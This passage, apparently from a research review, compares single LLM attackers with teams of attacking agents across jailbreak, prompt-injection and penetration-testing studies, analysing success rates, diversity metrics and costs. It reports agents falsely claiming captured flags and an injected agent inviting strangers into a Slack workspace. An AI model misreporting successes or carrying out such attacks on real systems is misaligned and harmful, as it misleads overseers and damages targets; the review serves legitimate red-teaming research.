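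Much of PIMiner's success comes from memory. Wang and colleagues removed the strategy library and the notes from other scenarios, so the attacker remembered only its attempts on the current scenario. The average success rate fell by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An outside attacker can apparently make up for some missing evidence about the target by remembering what worked elsewhere. The tasks differ too much from Kang and colleagues' to tell how much of that evidence memory can replace.

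A single attacker can also have the evidence that makes the target's session a good critic. GPT-Red is a single model that OpenAI trained to attack, using reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks. It tests each draft on the target with a tool that can return the target's full trajectory and feedback from judges, then revises the draft in the same context. Wallace and colleagues used their helpful-only model as the attacker and found that successive attempts through this tool succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. Access to the target's record is therefore separate from the number of sessions sharing the work, and Kang and colleagues' design changes both.

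Developers can get that access much more easily than outsiders can. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that the company trained against its browser agent. After every draft, a simulator gave this attacker the target's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outside users, and it calls the access an "asymmetric advantage" over real attackers.

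Tests that don't show the attacker the target's hidden reasoning can still favor the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give the attacker in *AutoPI* the user's task, the visible transcript and the verdict after every attempt. They call this deliberately permissive because a real attacker rarely knows the system it is attacking and risks being caught each time it fails.

The kind of attack also matters. In direct misuse, the attacker can ask the agent why it refused, though the answer may leave out the hidden reasoning. In prompt injection, where criticism from the target's session helped most in the main experiment, the attacker usually can't talk to the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that many agent programs are open source, so an attacker could build a close copy and study its failures. The attacker could also ask the copy for a diagnosis. But if the copy runs on a commercial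 model that hides its reasoning, the attacker would still lack some of the most useful evidence.

These attacks aren't easy even when the attacker can see the full conversation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that gave this view to 464 people, rather than to teams of models. They made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (about 3%). To count as a success, an attack also had to meet conditions for staying hidden from the user.

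## Do teams find a wider range of weaknesses?

There is little good evidence that a team finds more distinct weaknesses in a language model than a single attacker with the same budget. X-Teaming's attacks score as much more varied than those of an earlier method, but the scores only measure how much pieces of text differ, and very different texts can exploit the same weakness. Studies that count weaknesses more directly suggest that it helps to keep a record of earlier attempts and to mix different models, neither of which requires a team.

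### Wording, strategies and faults

Attacks can differ in their wording, their strategy (such as claiming authority or asking for fiction), or the fault (underlying defect) they exploit in the target. Two attacks exploit the same fault if a single repair would stop both. For example, if an agent never checks who sent an email, an attacker could exploit that fault with different wording and stories, posing as the user's manager in one email and as a bank in another.

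Faults matter most to a developer, who has to fix each one. Papers usually measure the text instead, because a program can do that automatically. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes two common measures. One counts the word sequences that texts share, as the BLEU score does, so a lower score means more variety. The other uses an embedding model, which turns each text x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning. The cosine distance between two texts is

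d(x, y) = 1 − φ(x)·φ(y) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(y)‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as the meanings diverge. The average distance over all pairs is a diversity score for the whole set.

Embedding distance captures changes in wording. It also captures some changes in strategy, because a new persona or story changes what the text is about. But it contains no information about the target, so it can't show whether two attacks exploit the same fault. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* warns that more varied embeddings don't necessarily mean more varied attack styles or kinds of harm. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) nevertheless uses the distance between successful attacks to measure the range of vulnerabilities its attacker finds.

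Embedding distance can also miss differences that matter. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read strangers' email addresses in the title of an empty Slack channel and invited those people into the workspace. If the same text appeared in an ordinary message, its embedding distance from the text in the title would be zero, but the agent might treat it differently.

A training experiment shows that embedding distance tracks strategy only loosely. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a single attacking model three times and rewarded it only for success. The success rate of its first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%, while the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell by 37% to 39%. Part of this fall comes from length, because the attacks had grown longer and shorter texts tend to be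 further apart. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to 32%.

Embedding distance fell by almost the same amount in all three runs, but the runs ended with very different strategies. In one, 79% of the successful attacks used a hypothetical or fictional framing. In another, only 32% did, and three other strategies each had between 17% and 30%. The strategy labels are rough, since a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions. Even so, a developer who looked only at the distances would have thought these two attackers were about equally varied.

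Raising an attacker's success rate can also reduce the variety of its attacks. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) points out that, with fixed computing resources, an attacker may cover more goals by relying on a few very effective strategies. An attacker with a high success rate may therefore be poor at finding unfamiliar weaknesses.

### X-Teaming's diversity scores

*X-Teaming* reports these average scores, where a higher score means more variety:

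| What the researchers compared | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the same goal | 0.278 | 0.702 |
| Successful attack messages for the same goal | 0.288 | 0.466 |

The comparison of plans is not quite fair because the two methods' plans are different kinds of text. For X-Teaming, the researchers embedded the persona, context and approach of ten randomly chosen plans per goal. For ActorAttack, they embedded descriptions of people or things and how they relate to the goal. X-Teaming's planner has to invent a new character and setting for each plan, which makes the embeddings differ even if the attacks work the same way.

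The comparison of messages is better because both methods send messages to the target. It covers three successful messages for each of 40 goals. X-Teaming's advantage here is 62% instead of 153%, which is still substantial.

One of the paper's examples shows why neither score measures the number of faults found. For a goal about a technical support scam, the planner's personas included a technology journalist, a psychologist, a drama teacher and an ethical hacker. The plans for this goal had an average score of 0.82. If the target helps all four personas because each gives a professional reason for asking, the four plans have exposed only one fault.

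### How much do more plans add?

X-Teaming varied the number of attack plans and measured how often the attacks succeeded, rather than how varied their text was. The target was the same safety-trained Llama 3 8B model as in the optimizer ablation, with the optimizer switched off. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40, and stayed there with 50. The researchers take this as a sign that the attack needs enough variety in its strategies.

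But 40 plans also mean four times as many conversations, and repetition alone raises the ASR. If every plan independently has the same chance q of succeeding on every goal, the expected ASR with n plans is 1 − (1 − q)^n. An ASR of 70.7% with 10 plans means that (1 − q)^10 = 0.293, so q is about 12%. With 40 plans, the expected share of goals on which every plan fails is 0.293^4, or 0.7%, so the expected ASR is 99.3%.

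Returns usually fall faster than this, partly because plans overlap. If 30 extra plans contain 10 new ideas and 20 rewordings that succeed or fail together with earlier plans, the attacker has 20 effective plans instead of 40, and the formula gives an ASR of 91.4%. If all 30 are rewordings, the ASR stays at 70.7%.

The other reason is unequal difficulty, which also slows the gains from repeated sampling. Suppose each plan has a 25% chance on 60% of the goals and a 4% chance on the rest. Ten plans succeed on 94% of the easier goals but only 34% of the harder ones. The ASR then rises more slowly even though the plans are fully independent:

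| Plans | X-Teaming's result | Independent plans, equal goals | Independent plans, unequal goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| 40 | 97.6% | 99.3% | 92.2% |
| 50 | 97.6% | 99.8% | 94.8% |

X-Teaming's result is close to what the simplest model predicts, but the test set is too small to conclude much from the difference. The reported rates are consistent with a set of 41 goals, in which case 97.6% means the attacks failed on only one. Under the simplest model, there is about a one in four chance that 40 plans would fail on at least one of the 41 goals. The flat stretch between 40 and 50 plans also depends on that one goal, so it is weak evidence that the planner could no longer produce new attacks.

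The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. X-Teaming also reached the same attack success rate with 10 plans and two optimizer retries, so variety wasn't the only way to achieve it.

### A list of strategies or repeated sampling?

A better control would repeat one strategy as many times as the team tries new ones. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in MT-JailBench. They compared the parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming that write the messages, and used X-Teaming's methods for rewriting messages and deciding when to retry with both. Each attack had up to 15 full runs per goal.

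Crescendo used the same general strategy in every run. Its runs differed only because of random sampling, with the randomness set high enough for repeated runs to take different paths. X-Teaming used a different strategy from a prepared list in each run. Crescendo reached a high attack success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more gradually to a comparable level.

The conversations also became more alike than the plans would suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity of messages from different runs on the same goal, where a higher number means less variety:

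| Target | Messages compared | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First turn | 0.811 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o | All turns | 0.815 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 70B | First turn | 0.784 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3 70B | All turns | 0.784 | 0.784 |

X-Teaming's first messages were slightly more varied, but the difference almost disappeared over the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversations converge because they all move towards the same harmful request. This would make it easier for a planner to vary the start of an attack than the end.

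This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need a list of strategies to reach a high ASR. With a small budget, the list may even be a disadvantage, since Crescendo got most of its successes sooner.

The comparison between Crescendo and X-Teaming is weaker evidence that planners add nothing, because their message writers differ in instructions and examples as well as in their source of variety. A planner might still help a given writer, even if a better writer doesn't need one. To test this, researchers could give X-Teaming's writer a single plan and sample from the writer 15 times.

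The experiment also provides little evidence about the range of weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues stopped pursuing each goal after the first success, which makes sense for measuring the ASR but leaves out any other strategies that would have worked. They conclude that an attacker needs conversations that "expose distinct failure modes", but they didn't count failure modes. A planner that doesn't help an attacker succeed once per goal could still help it find several different ways to make the model fail.

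### Variety from one model

A single model can produce varied tests if it sees what it has already written. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, tested this for agents that use tools. GPT-5 wrote 30 test cases for each combination of agent and risk category. Each case contains a task for the agent, the content of its environment and the sequence of tool calls that should lead to harm. The researchers counted the different sequences:

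| How GPT-5 wrote the 30 cases | Average number of different tool sequences |
|---|---|
| Each case independently | 15.6 |
| First a list of harmful outcomes, then each case independently | 18.3 |
| First a list of harmful outcomes, then each case after reading earlier ones | 28.4 |

Most of SIRAJ's gain came from showing the model earlier cases for the same outcome and instructing it to write something different. X-Teaming's planner is also given its earlier plans, so it has the same advantage. SIRAJ's result suggests that access to earlier attempts can provide variety without a separate planner and attacker.

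GPT-5's cases are often easy for an agent to recognise as harmful, so Zhou and colleagues trained a second, smaller model, Qwen3 8B, to make them more deceptive. It reads what the agent did in each failed attempt and revises the case, for up to three rounds. About 94% of the tool sequences were still unique after its revisions, but Qwen3 8B didn't create this variety, since its training rewarded it for preserving the original tool sequence.

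Differences in tool sequences reveal more about a target than differences in wording, because different tools may need different safeguards. However, the count uses sequences that GPT-5 predicted. In a check of successful attacks on GPT-5 mini, the agent carried out 63.5% of the predicted sequences in full. Two different sequences can also expose the same fault, for example if an agent will reveal a password both by email and in a public post.

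Memory doesn't always increase variety. In *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025), one model writes scenarios that might lead agents to behave unsafely. With Amazon's Nova Lite as the writer, the average BLEU score was about 0.60 without history and 0.72 to 0.85 with it, so the history made new scenarios more alike. The instructions probably explain much of the difference from SIRAJ. One of the two methods that used history told the model explicitly to write scenarios similar to earlier successes, whereas SIRAJ asked for something new.

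The choice of model had a larger effect. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the scenarios, the scores were between 0.31 and 0.40 with or without the history. A team that plans with a stronger model could therefore look more varied than a single attacker for reasons unrelated to how it divides the work.

### Counting what the attackers found

ASPIRE comes closer than these studies to testing whether separate roles widen the search. It looks for prompt injections that work against an agent. An "explore" expert proposes tests in unfamiliar areas, an "exploit" expert follows up promising results, and another component writes the actual text. Both experts use a shared map of how hostile content might travel through the agent to a harmful action. He and colleagues count each successful combination of consequence, injection method and location as one vulnerability:

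| Experts | Different vulnerabilities | Share of tests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Explore and exploit | 96 | 52.4% |
| Explore only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Exploit only | 24 | 45.5% |

The exploit expert succeeded more often than the explore expert but found far fewer vulnerabilities, so ranking them by success rate alone would have put them in the wrong order. Together they found 15 more vulnerabilities (19%) than the explore expert did alone, but teamwork may not be the reason. Each expert can propose up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so the pair could propose twice as many tests unless the explore expert received the other's share when it worked alone.

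In another ablation, one general-purpose model replaced both experts and used the same map, a shared record of what the attackers had learned. The percentage of successful tests fell from 52.4% to 34.7%, which supports giving the proposer a specialised role. No tests succeeded without the map, so it evidently mattered more than the second expert.

These counts are more informative than embedding distances, but they can include the same fault many times. An agent that obeys any instruction it finds in outside text would fail under many combinations, and one repair might prevent most of those failures.

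Distinct faults are easier to count in ordinary software, where researchers can trace a failure to a particular error in the code. In several studies where AI models look for such errors, different models miss different ones. In *ExploitGym* (2026), where agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 targets. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on another 56, and only GPT-5.5 on another 26.

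Some of that difference may be luck, because two runs of the same model also find different weaknesses. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses a method that would help here, comparing how often two programs fail the same tests with how often they would if their failures were independent. A few very hard tests can distort this comparison by making unrelated programs fail together.

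*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that all the models together found 265 separate causes of security flaws, while the best single configuration found 160. But the combined total comes from 48 runs (24 configurations with two runs each), and the best configuration's total comes from two. Only 38 of the 265 causes were found by just one model.

The fairest comparison is in *HoF-Bench* (2026), which holds the number of runs constant as models try to rediscover 95 known software flaws. Four runs of the best model found 65, while one run from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, even though three of those models were weaker than the best. Mixing models helped less than repeating runs, since going from one run to four added roughly 12 to 20 flaws for each model.

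Mixing models looks better when money is the limit. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of the best model cost $128. These gains come from pooling the results of separate attempts, so they support using several different attackers but don't show that those attackers should work together.

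## Do teams of hacking agents outperform single agents?

Teams of hacking agents usually don't outperform single agents, at least when the task is to break into one web application. A single agent solves about as many of these challenges as most teams running on the same model, though extra roles can make success more consistent. The most striking result credited to a team, on simulated company networks, came from one model with very good tools.

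This evidence comes from penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on computer systems. The agents attack ordinary software instead of a language model, so there is no target model that might refuse. Success is easier to check than in a jailbreak, since many of the tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the attacker must retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Researchers have also run single agents and teams on the same challenges with the same model, which is rare in jailbreak research.

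### An early team

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built one of the first teams of hacking agents, using GPT-4. A planner explored a website and decided what to try, a manager assigned the work, and six other agents carried out the attacks. Most of the six specialised in one kind of vulnerability each. The researchers tested the team on 14 real vulnerabilities that were newer than GPT-4's training data, without telling the agents what the vulnerabilities were.

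With one attempt per vulnerability, the team succeeded 18% of the time, 4.3 times the rate of a single GPT-4 agent. With five attempts, the team succeeded on 42% of the 14 vulnerabilities, only 2.0 times the single agent's rate, or about six vulnerabilities compared with three.

One attempt by the team could also contain many attempts by its members. In an example from the paper, the manager ran two specialists three times each before calling a third. The team's five attempts may therefore have involved much more work than the single agent's five. The specialists also had documents about their kind of vulnerability, and removing those documents cut the team's single-attempt success rate by a factor of 2.1. Replacing the specialists with one general agent cut it by the same factor.

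### Thirteen frameworks on the same model

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source agent frameworks built for penetration testing with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, which were given a short prompt and ordinary tools. Every system ran on DeepSeek v3.2 and attempted each of 22 web challenges twice. A success earned two points on an easy challenge, three on a medium one and five on a hard one, for a maximum of 130.

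| System | Design | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Team | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Plain Kimi CLI | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Plain Claude Code | Single agent | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
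| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |

The other seven frameworks, most of them teams, scored between 18 and 54. Three of the top six frameworks use a single agent, whether ranked by total score or by score on the easy and medium challenges alone. The plain coding agents each beat nine of the 13 specialised frameworks.

Two of the single-agent frameworks are described as having a second agent. CyberStrikeAI includes one that summarises long histories, and XBow-Competition includes one that helps with software tasks. Peng and colleagues counted both frameworks as single agents because neither called its second agent in these runs.

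The two highest scores went to teams, but the lead is small. CTFSOLVER's 11-point lead over XBow-Competition comes from one more success on the easy challenges and three more on the medium ones, out of 44 runs. CTFSOLVER also involves fairly little teamwork. One agent explores the website and suggests directions, then several identical agents pursue them in parallel until one succeeds. This is close to running several single attackers with different starting instructions, so the extra attempts may explain as much of its lead as the division of labour does.

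Small changes can also change how the frameworks rank. LuaN1aoAgent's score rose from 83 to 90 when the researchers removed its knowledge base, which put it ahead of CTFSOLVER. CyberStrikeAI scored 61 without its knowledge base, and 58 with 115 tools instead of 30.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice between the best team and the best single agent. The researchers ran both on four other models:

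| Model | CTFSOLVER (team) | XBow-Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

XBow-Competition's score varied by 44 points across models, while the largest gap between the two frameworks on any one model was 23 points. Some of the gaps come from implementation details. XBow-Competition treats any turn without a tool call as the end of the attack, and GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped after about 20 turns. CTFSOLVER limits each of its parallel agents to 30 turns, and Gemini ran out of turns on some challenges when it was close to a solution.

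With Opus 4.6, XBow-Competition did start to use its second agent on a few of the harder challenges. On one, the main agent identified the type of vulnerability and handed the rest to the second agent, which succeeded in a fresh context that didn't include the main agent's many failed attempts. Whether the framework works as a single agent or a small team can therefore depend on the model.

### Memory, tokens and false successes

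Peng and colleagues consider memory the main difference between strong and weak frameworks. Several teams lost information that a single agent would have kept. CHYing, which scored 40, kept only the last ten messages of its history. H-Pentest, which scored 48, began summarising once its context passed 6,400 tokens, often before it was clear which clues mattered.

A separate memory helps only if the agents use it. Tinyctfer's agent often wrote notes but read them in only two runs. In one, it was writing its final summary, and in the other, the notes led it to keep pursuing a wrong idea. SickHackShark's program instead puts the important findings back into the context before every call to the model.

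One challenge shows the value of an explicit memory particularly well because the attacker had to combine two vulnerabilities. Only five of 30 runs completed the attack. LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark each succeeded once, and in their failed runs they also recorded that they needed both vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute CTFSOLVER's one success to luck. However, when they switched three single-agent frameworks to Opus 4.6, all three solved the challenge reliably without such a memory. Good records seem to matter most when the model has trouble connecting its findings.

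Memory also explains how the two designs use tokens. A single agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every call, so each call gets more expensive as the attack goes on. A team can give each agent a smaller part of the history. These are averages for successful runs on DeepSeek v3.2, with tokens per call calculated from the paper's totals:

| Challenges | CTFSOLVER, total tokens | CTFSOLVER, per call | XBow-Competition, total tokens | XBow-Competition, per call |
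|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.71 million | 12,000 | 0.68 million | 23,000 |
| Medium | 1.54 million | 14,000 | 1.52 million | 33,000 |
| Hard | 1.59 million | 15,000 | 1.92 million | 37,000 |

CTFSOLVER made about twice as many calls, so the token totals were almost equal on easy and medium challenges. On hard challenges the single agent used about 20% more tokens, but each framework had only two successful runs there. A team doesn't always save tokens. SickHackShark, for example, used unusually many because its agents kept rereading long reports and its tool descriptions took up about 7,000 tokens.

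Single agents and teams both reported successes that hadn't happened. According to the paper's introduction, eight of the 13 frameworks submitted at least one false flag, but its detailed table lists six. CHYing, a team, submitted false flags on nine challenges, and Tinyctfer, a single agent, did so on five. Usually the model mistook some other string for the flag. In a few cases the program around the model caused the error, for example by matching a placeholder the model wrote in its own text. In its failed run on the challenge with two vulnerabilities, SickHackShark worked out the right combination but mistook the output of its own test for the flag and stopped.

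These errors lower the scores by ending attacks too early, as TAP's weaker evaluator did. They can't inflate the scores, because the researchers know the real flags. A real penetration test has no flag to check against, so the customer could receive a report of a break-in that never happened. The errors still occurred with stronger models. CTFSOLVER produced a false flag with Opus 4.6, and XBow-Competition produced one with GPT-5.2.

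### One, two and three roles

The 13 frameworks differ in too many ways to show what an extra role contributes. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by adding roles one at a time. The simplest attacker is a single agent, the executor, which explores the website, plans the attack and carries it out. The second version adds an evaluator, which scores the executor's reason for each action and can send it back up to three times. The full team also has a planner, which receives the results of a first exploration and writes a plan for the other two.

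All three versions used GPT-5 and the same tools. Each attempted 30 web challenges three times, with up to 50 steps per run:

| Measure | Executor | Executor and evaluator | Planner, executor and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved at least once | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Challenges solved in all three runs | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Successful runs, of 90 | 45 | 50 | 53 |
| Average steps | 31.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
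| Average cost | $0.90 | $0.64 | $0.59 |
| Average time | 337 seconds | 799 seconds | 926 seconds |

The extra roles made the system more likely to solve a challenge on any given run, but they didn't raise the number of challenges it could solve. An attack success rate that counts a challenge as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds wouldn't show this difference. A tester who can repeat the attack can cover as many challenges with the single agent, though an attacker who gets only one try would prefer the team.

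The three-role team also cost less per success, at about $1.00 compared with about $1.80 for the executor alone (average cost divided by success rate). Much of the saving seems to come from failed runs. Successful runs averaged about 11 steps in every version, but when the executor alone was failing, it tended to pursue irrelevant ideas until it reached the 50-step limit. In failed runs, the full team gave up after about 40 steps on average. However, the team took almost three times as long.

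This is better evidence for separate roles than most of the jailbreak studies provide, because the model and tools stayed the same. But the effect on consistency is modest, at four more challenges out of 30. The experiment also doesn't show that planning needs its own session, because Bouchari and colleagues didn't test an executor that had to explore and write a plan before attacking. That setup might produce some of the same gain.

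Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, also solved 19 of the 30 challenges, and the researchers ran it only once on each. That is better than the three-role team's average of fewer than 18 per run and the executor's 15. Claude Code can create helpers with separate contexts, but it rarely did. It cost more, at $1.26 per challenge, and used a different model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of roles.

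Claude Code also failed most of the challenges that the full team failed. The planner identified the vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the team turned 19 of those plans into successful attacks. Neither the researchers' own systems nor Claude Code identified the other seven vulnerabilities. Some failures came from missing tools, such as a browser, which dividing the work among agents cannot supply. Other challenges required several actions at the same moment. A team could help with these, but the researchers' agents worked strictly in sequence, and Claude Code never identified the need for parallel helpers.

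### Teamwork or more attempts?

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, found a larger gain in success, but from agents that didn't cooperate. They built 20 small vulnerable services, ten web services and ten compiled programs, and tested five agent designs with three models. Each combination of design and model attacked every service with and without access to the source code, for 600 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if the agent named the right vulnerability and demonstrated it.

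The designs differ in how many suspected vulnerabilities they can test:

| Design | Suspected vulnerabilities tested | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent's whole list | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three independent agents | Three agents' whole lists | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | At most two | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner with specialists | One | 36.7% | $0.115 |
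| Mixed design with two branches | Two | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The three independent agents are copies of the single agent. They exchange no messages, and the program keeps the best result. Multiplying cost per success by the success rate gives about nine cents per run for the three copies and three cents for the single agent, so the winning design simply used three times as much effort. If each attempt had an independent 50.8% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 88% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, probably because all three agents tended to fail on the same services.

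The central planner's poor result is also weak evidence against planners. The planner wrote an ordered list of suspected vulnerabilities, but the program tested only the first one, while the single agent could work through its list until something succeeded. The planner might have done much better if the program had also tested its second idea.

Repetition helped most when the agents couldn't read the source code. Without the code, the three copies beat the single agent by 20.0 points, compared with 6.7 points when the code was available. This may be because an agent without the code has to guess more, which makes extra attempts more useful.

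### What Incalmo adds to one model

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. The paper simulated 40 company networks with 22 to 50 machines each, where an attacker has to break into one machine and use it to reach others. The Incalmo system captured at least one important machine or data set in 37 of the networks. The best competing system, a single model with a command line and a prompt written with a security expert, did so in three. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five trials per network.

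Surveys of the field treat this as a success for teams. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) both list Incalmo as multi-agent. These labels aren't very reliable, since the surveys disagree about another system, CHECKMATE, which the first calls multi-agent and the second single-agent.

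Incalmo's standard version is a single attacker with powerful tools, not a team, because one language model session makes all the decisions. The model chooses among five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining more control over a machine, searching for information and copying data out. The "task agents" that carry these out are ordinary programs with fixed instructions. Other programs keep a database of what the attacker has discovered, work out possible routes through the network and maintain the connections to captured machines.

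Singer and colleagues removed or replaced these parts in smaller experiments:

| Version | Networks with a success |
|---|---|
| Full Incalmo, with ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| The model can't query the database and route finder | 1 to 5 fewer than the full version |
| 19 low-level actions replace the five tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Sonnet 3.5 plans, and more sessions of it carry out every task | 0 of 3 |

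The ready-made tasks were essential. Without them, the model had to assemble attack methods itself from 19 low-level actions, and it failed even though those actions covered the same techniques. The competing system had a similar problem. Between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network, and it carried out some of the relevant steps incorrectly.

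Ready-made actions weren't enough on their own, though. When the researchers tried Caldera, an established attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, it made almost no progress on ten of the networks and often attacked its own machine. Incalmo's success seems to depend on both a model that can choose the next step and reliable programs that can carry it out.

The paper comes closest to testing a real team in the last row of the table, where the team failed on all three networks. This may be partly because each model-based task agent had only ten interactions per task. When a model replaced just one of the five programs, whether Incalmo succeeded depended on which one. It succeeded on all three networks when the model handled only the moves between machines.

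The gap of 37 to 3 probably also overstates how well Incalmo would do elsewhere. The same researchers built the networks and the attack library, the networks contained only known vulnerabilities, and nobody was defending them. An attacker succeeded on a network if it captured just one important asset in one of five trials. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on only 28 networks and captured every important asset on only nine.

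### One application or many machines

The tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, estimate that web challenges like those in the two CTF comparisons typically take one to three steps. Incalmo's networks require between five and 104 tasks. One context can hold everything the attacker learns during a short challenge, but on a network, a password from one machine may become useful only much later, on a different machine.

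Deng and colleagues ran five existing systems on both kinds of problem. On 104 web challenges, the systems solved between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The researchers describe this as convergence, because the best system solved 44% more challenges than the worst with GPT-4o but only 22.5% more with GPT-5. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to 9. AutoPT, the single agent in the comparison, stayed near the bottom, at 28% and then 40%. These results favor teams somewhat more than the 13-framework comparison does, but the five systems also differ in their tools and sources of knowledge.

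Using GPT-5, four of the systems each captured one machine on a five-machine network, and Cochise captured two. The researchers classify Cochise as a team, but they classify two of the systems that captured only one machine as teams too. Unlike the other systems, Cochise has a collection of actions made for this type of network, and it had no comparable advantage on web challenges. Incalmo's result follows the same pattern.

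The researchers also examined 200 failed attacks. On the web challenges, better tools would resolve 68% of the failures. On the five-machine network, 79% were failures of planning or memory that better tools wouldn't fix, such as forgetting a password or spending too long on one route. Better tools did make the difference in Incalmo, but those tools also store discoveries and work out routes, so they handle much of the planning and memory that usually fails.

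Deng and colleagues' system, PentestGPT v2, addresses these failures by estimating how hard each route is, abandoning the unpromising ones, and keeping its findings outside the model's context. It captured four of the five machines, while earlier systems captured at most two. In a controlled test, adding the difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%. A single agent could also use difficulty estimates and an external memory, so this improvement isn't specific to teams.

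Incalmo's result may also depend on the model. Its main comparison used Sonnet 4, which is considerably weaker than later models, and a newer model with only a command line might need less help. The studies of web challenges did not test attacks across linked machines. To find out whether teamwork helps on a network, researchers would have to give Incalmo's tasks and database to both a single planning session and a group of them, with the same model and number of tokens.

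## Why does dividing the work help in some cases and hurt in others?

Dividing a task among agents helps when they can work on separate parts of it, or when a single agent's context would grow too long. It hurts when each step depends closely on the one before, because agents lose information when they hand work to each other. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary tasks, and only some of it applies to attacks. Much of the theory concerns teams that must agree on one answer, whereas an attacker needs only one of many attempts to succeed.

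### The same designs on different tasks

The broadest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with four kinds of team (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid). They ran 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. Every design had the same tools and prompts and, in principle, the same amount of computation. None of the benchmarks tests attacks, although one includes some computer-security tasks.

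These are the single agent's success rates and the relative changes for two of the team designs:

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Business workflows | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
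| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Over all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

The agents' records help explain the two extremes. A question about a company's finances divides naturally, so one agent can read the news while another reads official filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and crafted it. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another do the crafting, while a third checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

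Single agents and teams probably used less equal amounts of computation than the paper suggests. According to its appendix, a single agent could run 10 iterations and a centralised team up to 45 (three agents with three iterations each in up to five rounds). Single agents also had about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, with almost the same overall success rate, so the teams must have used more tokens. The extra computation makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less convincing.

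Kim and colleagues also find that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a task. They call this their most robust result, but the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105 when they accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The rule still held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations when they added two more benchmarks. If it applied to attacks, teams should help most against resistant targets. The jailbreak results don't clearly show this, since X-Teaming did better than Crescendo on GPT-5 but far worse on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

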